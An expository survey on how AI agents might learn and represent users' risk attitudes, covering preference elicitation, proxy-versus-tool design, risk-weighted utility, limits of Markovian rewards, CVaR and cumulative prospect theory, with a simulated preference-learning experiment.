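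Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three ways of fitting an agent to a user, and they judge each mainly by the data it needs. Imitation learning trains the agent on what the user has done, for example in a trading app. Such records show choices with real consequences, but they often omit the options the user turned down. Even if the records include a safer fund, buying a riskier one doesn't show that the user preferred it if they never looked at the safer one.

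Prompting means telling the agent in words how much risk to take, so it can use users' self-reports. It takes little effort, and users can also correct the agent in words. It fails when users don't know their own attitude to risk or can't describe it. Language models also tend to apply instructions too broadly, so a request to be careful with savings might make the agent overcautious about restaurant bookings.

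Clatterbuck and colleagues are most sceptical of preference modelling, the approach used in preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). They conclude that hypothetical lottery choices, which are the natural data for teaching a model a risk attitude, depend too much on stakes, wording and context. A model fitted closely to those choices would also fit their noise. The objection is weaker for questions about realistic choices in the agent's own area of work, which Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend to developers who still want to use preference modelling. Nobody has shown that a user's answers about delivery van routes are as unstable as answers about abstract lotteries.

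They propose starting with the 0-to-10 question and assigning each user to one of five classes. In their example of an assistant that plans international flights, users who answer 0 or 1 arrive six hours early, those in the middle class (4 to 6) three hours, and those who answer 9 or 10 one hour. Developers would label possible actions from very safe to very risky, using expert judgement or data such as the worst 5% of outcomes. The agent could then adjust to the user's behaviour, but only within one area, so that what it learned about flights would not affect its decisions about health.

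Coarse classes suit noisy data, because a small change in the answer usually leaves the user in the same class. But someone still has to decide that a 5 means three hours at the airport, and the survey evidence doesn't help with that. The findings of Dohmen and colleagues suggest that asking about risk in the agent's own area, instead of risk in general, would be a simple improvement. The correlation between the two answers is about 0.5, so the general answer accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the area-specific one.

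Group averages are a poor substitute for asking users. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention them as a possible starting point but warn about stereotyping. Women in the German survey were less willing to take risks than men, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would still be more willing than a randomly chosen man about 43% of the time. The direction of a group difference is also easy to get wrong. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Dohmen and colleagues for the claim that tall people and people with highly educated parents tend to be more risk-averse, but Dohmen and colleagues found that both groups are more willing to take risks.

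### An agent as proxy or as tool

Even perfect measurements of a user's risk attitude would leave open whether the agent should copy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of an agent. A proxy represents its user and takes the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer sets or limits, although users may choose between several versions.

The case for a proxy is strongest when an agent acts in the user's name, for instance by writing their emails or arranging their meetings, because other people will treat its decisions as the user's own. Another argument is that ignoring a person's risk attitude can harm them. If a financial adviser secretly bet a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot and won, many people in the client's position would feel wronged, because they care about which risks others take with their savings. If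 a risk attitude is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing, but there is still a reason to respect their choice, since overriding it for their own good is paternalistic.

The first argument for making the agent a tool is other people's safety. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that copies the attitude of a passenger who is extremely averse to being late. The car might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit to have the best chance of arriving on time, endangering everyone else on the road. Developers can rule this out with fixed limits. They can also test a small number of versions thoroughly and publish how often each one misses a flight or loses money, which is much harder when every user has a different agent.

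Developers have duties whichever model they choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from the duty of care in negligence law, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A developer who never tests how an agent behaves under uncertainty is negligent, and one who knows it takes unreasonable risks and releases it without precautions is reckless. They expect that an accurate proxy might shift some legal liability to the user, but that the developer would still be morally responsible for supplying it.

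Clatterbuck and colleagues' main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. US investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver being distracted by her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a company can assign legal liability to a person who was never in a position to prevent the harm. A user who clicks "accept" on a risk setting without understanding what the agent will do could be made liable in the same way.

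Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool model. They appeal to other people's safety, which justifies limits but is no reason to overrule a user within those limits when the user's decisions affect only themselves. Because measurements of risk attitudes are noisy, it makes sense to offer a few classes of attitude instead of fitting each user precisely, but users can still choose their own class. An intermediate design in the report, which copies the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable, fits these arguments better than either pure model.

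Developers also need a default for users whose attitude to risk they don't know. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes assuming the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. She argues that a driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing them, but doesn't need permission to repair them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts exposing someone to a loss as a harm but ignores the harm of denying them a chance to gain. They reproduce a hypothetical calculation for 1970 to 2014 from the broker Charles Schwab, in which a conservative portfolio turned $10,000 into $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and an aggressive one turned it into $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A client who would have accepted the larger loss could reasonably complain if a cautious default had put them in the conservative portfolio.

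### Which part of the attitude to copy

The same cautious answer can have different causes. One user may have a concave utility function for money. Another may value every euro equally but give less weight to the chance of a good outcome. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, describes both. It ranks the outcomes from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ) and calculates

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

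where pₖ is the probability of getting at least xₖ, and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case, which makes them more cautious.

A user with linear utility and r(p) = p² values the delivery agent's risky route at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, the same as the square-root user's certainty equivalent. Both users value a chance p of winning X, and otherwise nothing, at p²X, so even careful answers to the German price list cannot distinguish them. But the square-root user values an even chance of 100 or 400 at 225, while the other user values it at 175. If the alternative were a certain 200, only the square-root user would gamble, so an agent that assumed the wrong cause of the user's risk aversion would make the wrong choice.

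Whether an agent should copy a user's risk function depends partly on whether it is rational to have one. Buchak thinks it can be. Two people may want the same things equally and still reasonably choose different strategies, because one of them thinks it better to guarantee something of moderate value than to have only a chance of something excellent.

Her theory also allows a common pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a lottery with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. No utility function permits both. With money in millions, the first preference requires

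0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

and the second requires the opposite. In Buchak's theory, a person with square-root utility and r(p) = p² has both preferences. The certain million scores 1 against 0.99 for the lottery, and the 10% chance of 5 million scores 0.022 against 0.012.

Defenders of expected utility reply that rational preferences must satisfy axioms that these choices violate, and that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run. In practice, people with such preferences can also make plans that they later abandon. Suppose the lottery has two stages. In the first, the person has an 89% chance of receiving 1 million. If they don't receive it, they choose between a certain 1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million. Before the first stage, the person with square-root utility and r(p) = p² would plan to take the certain million. If they reach the choice, however,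 the gamble scores 1.85 and the certain million scores 1, so they take the gamble. An agent that copied this attitude and re-evaluated its options at each step would do the same.

Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, agree that risk deserves separate weight but reject Buchak's formula. They object that it violates betweenness, the principle that if you are indifferent between two options, you should be just as happy to let a coin decide between them. In their alternative, the weights depend on how good the outcomes are.

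This disagreement is a reason for developers not to remove a user's risk weighting by default. If Buchak is right, an agent that kept the user's utilities but discarded the weighting would replace one reasonable strategy with another without the user's permission. Even if her critics are right that the weighting leaves the user worse off in some way, the agent can explain the disadvantage and ask whether the user accepts it.

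An agent has much less reason to follow some features of people's answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. An agent cannot copy both answers, and most people would probably reject at least one of them once they saw the two descriptions together.

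Overweighting small probabilities, a central feature of prospect theory, is a harder case because it can look like prudence. Suppose a user would pay 3 dollars per trip to avoid a 1% chance of losing 100 dollars. If a single loss of 100 dollars would put them out of business, the payment may be sensible. If they could easily absorb the loss, they may simply be treating 1% as if it were 3%. Over 1,000 such trips, an agent following this preference would spend 3,000 dollars to avoid expected losses of 1,000 dollars. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing more than 3,000 dollars without the payments is less than one in a million.

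A developer could show the user these totals before the agent adopts the rule. If the user still wants to pay, that is a considered answer, and an agent that affects only that user's money should follow it. A user who changes their mind has found the error themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a similar check after a bad result, in which the agent tells the user that the outcome had, for example, a 20% chance and asks whether to keep making such decisions. Both checks need less precise measurement than separating utility from risk weights, which requires several consistent answers about lotteries from the same person.

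## Whether a reward function can carry a risk attitude

Suppose the designer has learned from the questions that the delivery agent's user has square-root utility for money. For a single trip, the designer can set the reward to the square root of the payment, and the agent will take the safe route. On a second trip, however, the same payment adds less to the user's utility. A first payment of 5 raises it by 2.24, and another 5 adds only 0.93. If the two trips involve the same states and actions, a Markovian reward must still give both payments the same value.

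A learner that fits such a reward can only approximate the user's preferences. Suppose the user compares each pair of three outcomes (no payment, one payment of 5 and two payments of 5) equally often, and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Without discounting, the best-fitting reward is about 1.50 per payment. An agent trained on it is indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing, while the user prefers the certain 5 (an expected utility of 2.24 against 1.58). More answers would not help, because the model cannot represent the user's utility curve.

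Rewarding the square root of each payment fails in a different way. Over 100 trips, the safe route earns exactly 500. The risky route earns 550 on average, with an 18% chance of earning less than 500. A user whose utility is the square root of the total prefers 100 risky trips (expected utility 23.42, against 22.36 for the safe route), but the agent would take the safe route every time, because it treats each trip as if it were the only one.

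### The limit on Markovian rewards

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. Take two Markovian rewards with the same discount factor γ, and call their returns G₁ and G₂. Suppose that they order all trajectories alike:

G₁(τ) ≤ G₁(τ′) exactly when G₂(τ) ≤ G₂(τ′), for all trajectories τ and τ′

If γ is at least 0.5, then there are constants a and b, with b > 0, such that

G₁(τ) = a + b·G₂(τ) for every trajectory τ

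If two Markovian rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive change of scale and a constant shift (an affine transformation), which never affects which of two lotteries has the higher expected return. So if money is the return of one Markovian reward, another can depart from risk neutrality in money only by ranking some trajectories differently than money does. For example, a reward equal to the square root of each payment values two payments of 5 at 4.47 and a single payment of 10 at 3.16, although the total money is the same.

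It follows that no Markovian reward has a return equal to one of the usual risk-averse utilities of another reward's return c:

| Utility | Formula |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − exp(−αc), with α > 0 |
| Power | (c^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α), with α > 0 and α ≠ 1 |
| Logarithmic | ln c |
| Quadratic | c − αc², with α > 0 and c no larger than 1/(2α) |

Square-root utility is the power form with α = 0.5, apart from a change of scale. (Skalse and Abate print the exponential form without the minus sign in the exponent, which would make more money worse, but their result also covers the standard form.)

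In outline, the proof uses trajectories made up of only two state–action pairs, those with the highest and lowest reward under the first reward function. Step t has weight γᵗ in the return, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the return of such a trajectory depends only on the total weight of the steps that use the highest-reward pair. When γ is at least 0.5, this weight can be made any number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) by choosing which steps use that pair, much as any number between 0 and 1 can be written in binary. Both G₁ and G₂ change in proportion to the weight, so on these trajectories one return is a straight-line function of the other.

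Every other trajectory has a G₁ between the lowest and highest possible values, so some mixture of the best and worst pairs has the same G₁. The two rewards order trajectories the same way, including ties, so the trajectory and the mixture also have the same G₂. The straight-line relationship between G₁ and G₂ therefore holds for all trajectories.

This proof requires γ to be at least 0.5, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether another proof could avoid that condition. Some condition on γ is necessary, as an example with γ = 0.1 and three possible rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 shows. Everything after the first step is then worth at most 0.11, so the first step at which two trajectories differ in reward always decides their order. Raising the middle reward to 0.6 leaves the order of all trajectories unchanged, but the new returns are not an affine transformation of the old ones. The condition makes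 little difference in practice, where discount factors are typically 0.9 or higher.

### Why money in hand matters

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example that makes the limit easier to see. A person chooses between 50 euros for certain and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to gamble if they have already earned 1,000 euros, but think the certain 50 may be better for someone who has earned nothing. Economists call this pattern decreasing risk aversion. The example does not specify the odds, but square-root utility and an even chance of winning produce the pattern:

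| Already earned | Utility of the certain 50 | Expected utility of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 7.07 | 6.12 | Certain 50 |
| 1,000 euros | 32.40 | 32.77 | Gamble |

If the state doesn't record earlier earnings, an agent with a Markovian reward makes the same choice in both cases, because those earnings add equally to both options and cancel out. Either choice is wrong in one of the cases. For a user with nothing, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 37.50 euros, so an agent that always gambles costs them the equivalent of 12.50 euros. For a user with 1,000 euros, the certainty equivalent is 73.69 euros, so an agent that always takes the safe option costs them the equivalent of 23.69 euros.

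Lazzati and Metelli also prove that in at least one environment, the best policy that ignores past earnings falls 0.5 short of the best possible expected utility, on a scale from 0 to the number of steps. So the loss can be substantial, but the proof does not establish how common such environments are. In a deterministic environment there is no loss, because each sequence of actions leads to one known total and the highest total is best under every increasing utility function. Deterministic benchmarks therefore cannot reveal whether a reward function has captured a user's risk attitude.

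In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which preferences a Markovian reward can represent. They add a fifth axiom to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose a person prefers one future to another. If the same step comes before both futures, the fifth axiom allows the difference in utility between them to shrink by a factor between 0 and 1, but the preference may not change in any other way. This factor acts as a discount and can differ from one step to another.

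The square-root user violates this axiom. Before earning anything, they prefer the certain 50 euros to the gamble by 0.95 units of utility. After a step that pays 1,000 euros, they prefer the gamble by 0.36 units. The axiom would therefore require a discount factor of −0.38, but a discount factor cannot be negative.

Exponential utility satisfies the axiom when payments are never negative and the user does not discount them. For a payment r followed by some future income,

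u(r + future income) = [1 − exp(−αr)] + exp(−αr) · u(future income)

An agent can therefore maximise expected exponential utility with a Markovian reward of 1 − exp(−αr) for each payment r, if it also multiplies the value of everything after that payment by exp(−αr). With α = 0.1, two payments of 5 give 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.63, which is the exponential utility of 10. This shows that Skalse and Abate's negative result for exponential utility depends on their assumption of a single fixed discount factor.

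It also fits the discussion of the entropic risk measure in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026), by Santos, Vital and colleagues. For rewards, this measure is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, and in a standard environment an agent can optimise it with a policy that ignores past earnings. But it only suits users whose choices don't depend on past earnings either. A user with exponential utility who refuses the gamble with nothing in hand also refuses it with 1,000 euros, and Lazzati and Metelli don't expect most people to behave that way.

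### How much the theorem rules out

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment can never produce. A particular environment rules out most of these sequences, and a risk attitude may be easier to express over the rest. For instance, if a game displays its score on the screen, the state contains the running total, so a Markovian reward can give each point less value as the score rises.

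The clearest exception is a tree-shaped environment, in which only one path leads to each state and no reward follows the end of a path. Each state identifies everything that has happened so far, so the return can be any function of money. A single trip by the delivery van is a small tree, which is why the square root of the payment worked there.

Skalse and Abate give two reasons for not relying on this exception. A designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct the reward, and the same reward would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The first reason is weaker in preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), because the learner fits the reward to the user's answers, so no designer has to construct it. But the second still applies. Suppose that during training an agent always has 1,000 euros when it reaches the gamble. A reward that correctly favours the gamble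 in training will still favour it in a new environment where the agent arrives with nothing.

The theorem also requires the new reward to rank all trajectories correctly, whereas a user may only care about the final policy. Making one policy optimal is often trivial. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of 0 for the actions it prescribes and −1 for all others makes it optimal.

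Skalse and Abate set the higher standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training finds. A reward of 0 or −1 per action ranks them poorly because a van loses one point whether it once takes a slightly slower road or once risks the whole business. The designer would also need to know the right policy already to write such a reward, and the preference data are meant to reveal that policy. This kind of reward also fails when the right action depends on money that the state does not record.

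### Adding the running total to the state

The usual remedy is to let the agent keep count. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, add the accumulated reward y to the ordinary state x. The agent receives nothing during the task and a reward of u(y) at the end. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem over the pairs (x, y), so a planner can solve it by working backwards from the last step:

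V₀(x, y) = u(y)

Vₙ(x, y) = maxₐ E[ Vₙ₋₁(x′, y + r(x, a)) ]

Here Vₙ is the highest expected utility with n steps left, r(x, a) is the original reward for taking action a, and x′ is the next state. In the 50-euro example, y = 0 and y = 1,000 are now different states, and the agent takes the certain 50 in the first and the gamble in the second. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, under mild technical conditions, some optimal policy uses only the current state and the running total. If the user discounts later rewards, the state needs one more component to track the discount.

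They illustrate the method with a gambler who repeatedly stakes part of their capital on a game with a fixed chance of winning. Here the state is already the running total. With a power utility, the best fraction to stake doesn't depend on the gambler's capital or on how many games remain. For square-root utility and a 60% chance of winning, their formula gives a stake of 38% of capital. A risk-neutral gambler would stake everything each time. Over ten games, this would multiply the starting capital by about six on average, but leave the gambler with nothing 99.4% of the time.

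Tracking the running total increases the number of states. A van that earns 0, 5 or 11 per trip can have 66 different totals after ten trips. Lazzati and Metelli warn that in less regular cases, the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A neural network can take the total as an input, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each one, but it does need enough training at different totals to learn how its behaviour should change.

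Software can count the total if it is an amount of money. In preference learning, however, the total may be a sum of learned rewards, which changes whenever the learner updates the reward function, so the same history can correspond to different states at different points in training. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by separating the reward, which describes the task, from a utility function, which describes the user's risk attitude. Their method learns the utility function from demonstrations once the reward is known.

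### Scoring whole trajectories

A reward model can also take the entire trajectory as input and give it a single score, which replaces the sum of step-by-step rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. Such a model can assign 0 to no payment, 2.24 to one payment of 5 and 3.16 to two payments of 5, which a Markovian reward could not.

In principle, this is enough for every user who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. As Bowling and colleagues point out, such a user has a utility u for every history, and the designer can define the reward for each step as the change in utility that it causes:

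r(step after history h) = u(h followed by the step) − u(h)

These changes add up to the utility of the complete history, so a reward that depends on the history can represent the risk attitude. A Markovian reward failed because it could not depend on the history. An agent whose reward does may need to remember everything that has happened.

Optimisation is the main difficulty. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe arbitrary functions of the trajectory as generally intractable to optimise, and they suspect the same of all the most expressive options. A single score at the end of a long task gives the agent little information about which actions helped. This may explain why many earlier reward models scored one transition at a time. Subramani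 and colleagues observe that this approach implicitly assumes a Markovian reward can express the task.

Reward models for language models avoid much of this difficulty because a whole response usually counts as one action. Even if the designer treats each word as a separate action, the state is the text so far, which only one sequence of words can produce. This makes text generation tree-shaped, so Skalse and Abate's restriction does not apply within a response. The reward model can represent a user for whom one dangerous error outweighs many small improvements, if the training data show this preference.

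The same restriction applies when a developer adds up scores from separate responses. Suppose an assistant decides 100 insurance claims, and a reward model scores each decision without seeing the others. The sum of the scores cannot reflect that a tenth large loss would hurt the company more than the first. The reward model would have to see all the decisions together, or a running total of the losses, to account for that.

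### Attitudes that no score can express

Even a score for the whole trajectory cannot represent a user who ranks policies by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst fraction of cases, because such rankings can violate the independence axiom, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Under this axiom, if you prefer lottery A to lottery B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and a third lottery C to a coin toss between B and C. Anyone who maximises the expectation of a score obeys the axiom, because C contributes the same amount to the expected score of both coin tosses.

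CVaR violates it. Suppose that before each trip a customer may offer the delivery van a contract that pays 20. If the offer comes, the van accepts and has no route to choose. Otherwise, the policy chooses between the safe route, which pays 5, and the risky route, which pays 11 or nothing with equal chance.

| Chance of a contract | Measure | Safe route | Risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
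| 0 | CVaR at α = 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Safe |
| ½ | CVaR at α = 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | Risky |
| 0 | Expected square-root utility | 2.24 | 1.66 | Safe |
| ½ | Expected square-root utility | 3.35 | 3.07 | Safe |

If contracts never come, the worst half of cases on the risky route all pay nothing. If they come half the time, the worst half is all the trips without a contract, which on the risky route pay 11 or nothing and average 5.5, more than 5.

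Now let s be any score for trajectories, and let q be the chance of a contract. The safe route's advantage in expected score is

(1 − q) · [ s(safe, 5) − ½ s(risky, 11) − ½ s(risky, 0) ]

This expression has the same sign for all q < 1. A score therefore favours the same route at q = 0 and q = ½, while CVaR at α = 0.5 favours the safe route in one case and the risky route in the other. Giving the reward model more of the trajectory would not help.

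A designer can still find a score that leads to the best CVaR policy in one known environment. In this example, the score can be the payment up to a cap. A cap of 5 leads to the correct choice when there are no contracts, and a cap of 11 does so when contracts come half the time. But with a cap of 11 and no contracts, the risky route has an expected score of 5.5 against 5, so the agent takes the route the user wants to avoid. The right cap depends on the probabilities in the environment, so a reward model fitted in one environment may give the wrong cap for another.

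Penalising variance leads to the same inconsistency. Suppose a user ranks lotteries by the mean minus three times the variance. A guaranteed 1 scores 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75, so the user prefers the guaranteed 1. If each option applies with probability one half and the user otherwise receives 2, the scores become 0.75 and 1.19, and the preference reverses. In the first comparison, the user also turns down a free chance of extra money, so a variance penalty is a doubtful model of what a cautious person wants. Bowling and colleagues find a similar reversal in objectives that maximise one expected total while keeping another above a limit.

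*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and, citing the Allais paradox, describes the independence axiom too broadly as ruling out risk-sensitive objectives. Anyone with a concave utility function, such as the square-root user, is risk-averse and satisfies the axiom. The axiom does exclude CVaR, and also Buchak's risk-weighted utility when the risk function is not a straight line, since that theory then permits the Allais choices.

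No reward function can make expected reward agree with all the preferences of users with such attitudes, so the designer has to change what the algorithm maximises. This also makes planning harder. According to *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the usual step-by-step backward method cannot optimise CVaR directly, and one remedy is to add information to the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) combines an extended state with planning over the full distribution of returns, which makes it possible to pursue some goals that are not expected utilities. The extra information helps the planner, but the chosen risk measure still determines the goal, not the reward function.

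## When the learner assumes risk-neutral users

Even when a reward function can represent a user's utility, a learner must assume something about how the user values lotteries in order to fit the function to the user's answers. Learners usually assume that the user values an option at the sum of its outcomes' rewards, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. This assumption is correct for anyone who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including the square-root user.

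The assumption of risk neutrality fails for users who give probabilities more or less weight than their actual values. A learner that assumes users maximize expected reward has no parameter for this distortion, so it can fit their choices only by changing the rewards. The learned rewards then mix a user's attitude to risk with their judgement of how good or bad each outcome is.

### Mistaking a probability weight for a cost

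Suppose the user of a delivery robot considers a minor collision as bad as a 100-second delay. The robot can take a direct route with a 1% chance of a collision or a detour with no risk. A risk-neutral user would accept a detour that adds up to one second. The robot's user treats the 1% chance as if it were 5.7%, and so accepts up to 5.7 seconds.

A learner that assumes risk-neutral users fits the collision cost C to these answers by solving 0.01 × C = 5.7. It infers a cost of about 570 seconds, 5.7 times the true cost of 100 seconds. More answers about 1% risks would not correct the error, because a cost of 570 with no distortion predicts the same choices as a cost of 100 with distortion.

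For the same reason, the error is harmless as long as every collision risk stays at 1%. Now suppose the direct route has a 50% chance of a collision and the detour takes 60 seconds. The user gives this chance a weight of 46%, so they accept a detour of at most 46 seconds and choose the direct route. The agent multiplies 570 seconds by 50%, gets 285 seconds, and takes the detour.

| Chance of a collision | Weight the user gives it | Longest detour the user accepts | Collision cost that a linear learner infers |
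|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.25% | 2.25 seconds | 2,250 seconds |
| 1% | 5.68% | 5.68 seconds | 568 seconds |
| 10% | 16.9% | 16.9 seconds | 169 seconds |
| 50% | 46.0% | 46.0 seconds | 92 seconds |

The inferred cost therefore depends on which risks the questions included. Asking about several probabilities exposes the distortion, because no single cost fits all the answers.

The weights in the table come from a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec,

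w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^δ)

with δ = 0.69. At δ = 1 there is no distortion. When δ is below 1, probabilities under about 37% count for more than their size and larger ones count for less. The size of the error depends on the choice of formula. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who estimated the value 0.69 from people's choices about losses, used a different one:

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

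With the same δ, this formula turns 1% into 4.0%, so the learner would overestimate the collision cost by a factor of four.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Probability weighting is one part of cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 as a revision of their earlier theory. In CPT, a person first compares each outcome with a reference point, such as what they have now, and sees it as a gain or a loss. The value of a gain or loss x is

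v(x) = x^a for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for x < 0

The exponent a is usually below 1, so each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The number λ measures loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

The theory then turns probabilities into decision weights, starting from the extreme outcomes. Order the outcomes from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The weights are

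πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁) if xᵢ is a loss

πᵢ = w(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ) if xᵢ is a gain

and the value of the lottery is the sum of πᵢ v(xᵢ). A loss's weight is therefore the amount by which it raises the weighted chance of doing at least that badly. Losses and gains can have different values of δ, and Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains was 0.61.

Suppose a robot can wait outside a crowded corridor or enter it. Compared with waiting, entering has a 90% chance of gaining 10, a 9% chance of losing 5 by getting in someone's way, and a 1% chance of losing 100 in a collision. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates with Prelec's formula.

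| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value v(x) | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | 90% | 77.6% | 7.59 | 5.89 |
| Loss of 5 | 9% | 11.2% | −9.27 | −1.04 |
| Loss of 100 | 1% | 5.7% | −129.47 | −7.35 |

The total is −2.51, so the user wants the robot to wait, although entering gains 7.55 on average. A learner that assumes the user averages outcomes, and has the other two values right, can fit this choice only by setting the collision penalty above 855.

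Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) also allows the same person to be cautious about some gambles and bold about others. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a choice between 500 dollars for certain and a 10% chance of 5,000. They state that people take the certain 500, but gamble when the same amounts are losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, CPT predicts the opposite in both cases. A 10% chance of a gain is weighted as if it were about 19%, which makes the gamble worth 1.4 times as much as the certain 500. A 10% chance of losing 5,000 is about 1.3 times as bad as a certain loss of 500. CPT does predict the paper's pattern at moderate probabilities, for example when the gamble is an even chance of 1,000. Labelling a CPT user "risk-averse" is therefore not enough to predict their choices, which also depend on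 the probability and on whether the outcomes are gains or losses.

A learner that averages can represent some of CPT. If the reference point is fixed and the user doesn't distort probabilities, CPT reduces to expected utility with a bend in the utility curve at the reference point, which a flexible reward function can fit. But no choice of rewards can reproduce probability weighting at every probability.

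### A simulated test

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of misreading leads to bad choices. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene the robot had seven possible actions: go forward, slow down, stop, turn left, turn right, or go forward while turning left or right.

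The researchers ran each action 50 times with randomly varying pedestrian behaviour and recorded five features of every run. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features:

| Feature | Weight in the true reward |
|---|---|
| Closest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far the robot made pedestrians deviate | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
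| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Each action was a lottery over 50 equally likely outcomes, and three synthetic users compared pairs of actions. One user valued each action at its average reward. The other two followed cumulative prospect theory, one with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates and one with stronger distortions (a = 0.80, λ = 3 and δ = 0.50). All three chose between actions with Bradley–Terry noise, based on the difference between the values they placed on the two lotteries.

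Tung and colleagues then trained two learners on the answers. The linear learner assumed that users average over outcomes and estimated only the five weights, while the CPT learner estimated the weights and the CPT parameters together. On scenes that neither learner had seen, the researchers measured regret, meaning how much less the user valued the learned model's chosen action than their own choice.

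Averaged over five random seeds, the learner whose assumption matched the user had lower regret in every case. For both CPT users, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the linear learner's stayed higher. For the linear user, the linear learner did better. The CPT model includes linear users as a special case, but the CPT learner had more parameters to estimate from the same answers. A designer who does not know the user's type could fit both models and keep the one that better predicts held-out answers.

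The experiment used no human subjects, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Their simulated risk-sensitive users followed CPT exactly, as the CPT learner assumed, which is the most favourable case for that learner. Real users might follow CPT only roughly, or only for some risks.

The comparison also does not isolate probability weighting. The linear learner's reward was a weighted sum of five features, so it could not represent loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity either. A learner that averaged a more flexible reward might have closed part of the gap. With 50 runs per action, the rarest possible event had a probability of 2%, so the simulation could not include the very small risks that users distort most.

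Tung and colleagues suggest that the CPT learner separates what users value from how they weigh risk. Low regret alone does not establish this, because errors in the reward weights and errors in the CPT parameters can cancel out. Comparing the estimated reward weights with the true ones would test the claim directly. If the separation is correct, a designer could keep the user's reward and decide separately whether the agent should copy the user's distortion of risk.

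### Inferring risk attitudes from behaviour

Other researchers estimate a person's risk attitude from demonstrations, which are records of what the person does in an environment. The results below show what the data must be like for a learner to distinguish risk attitude from reward. They do not show how well these methods would work in preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), because demonstrations contain no comparisons between pairs of behaviours.

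Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the person values actions as a risk-sensitive version of Q-learning would. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return that follows action a in state x. After each step it calculates the surprise y, the difference between what happened and what it expected:

y = r + γ · max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)

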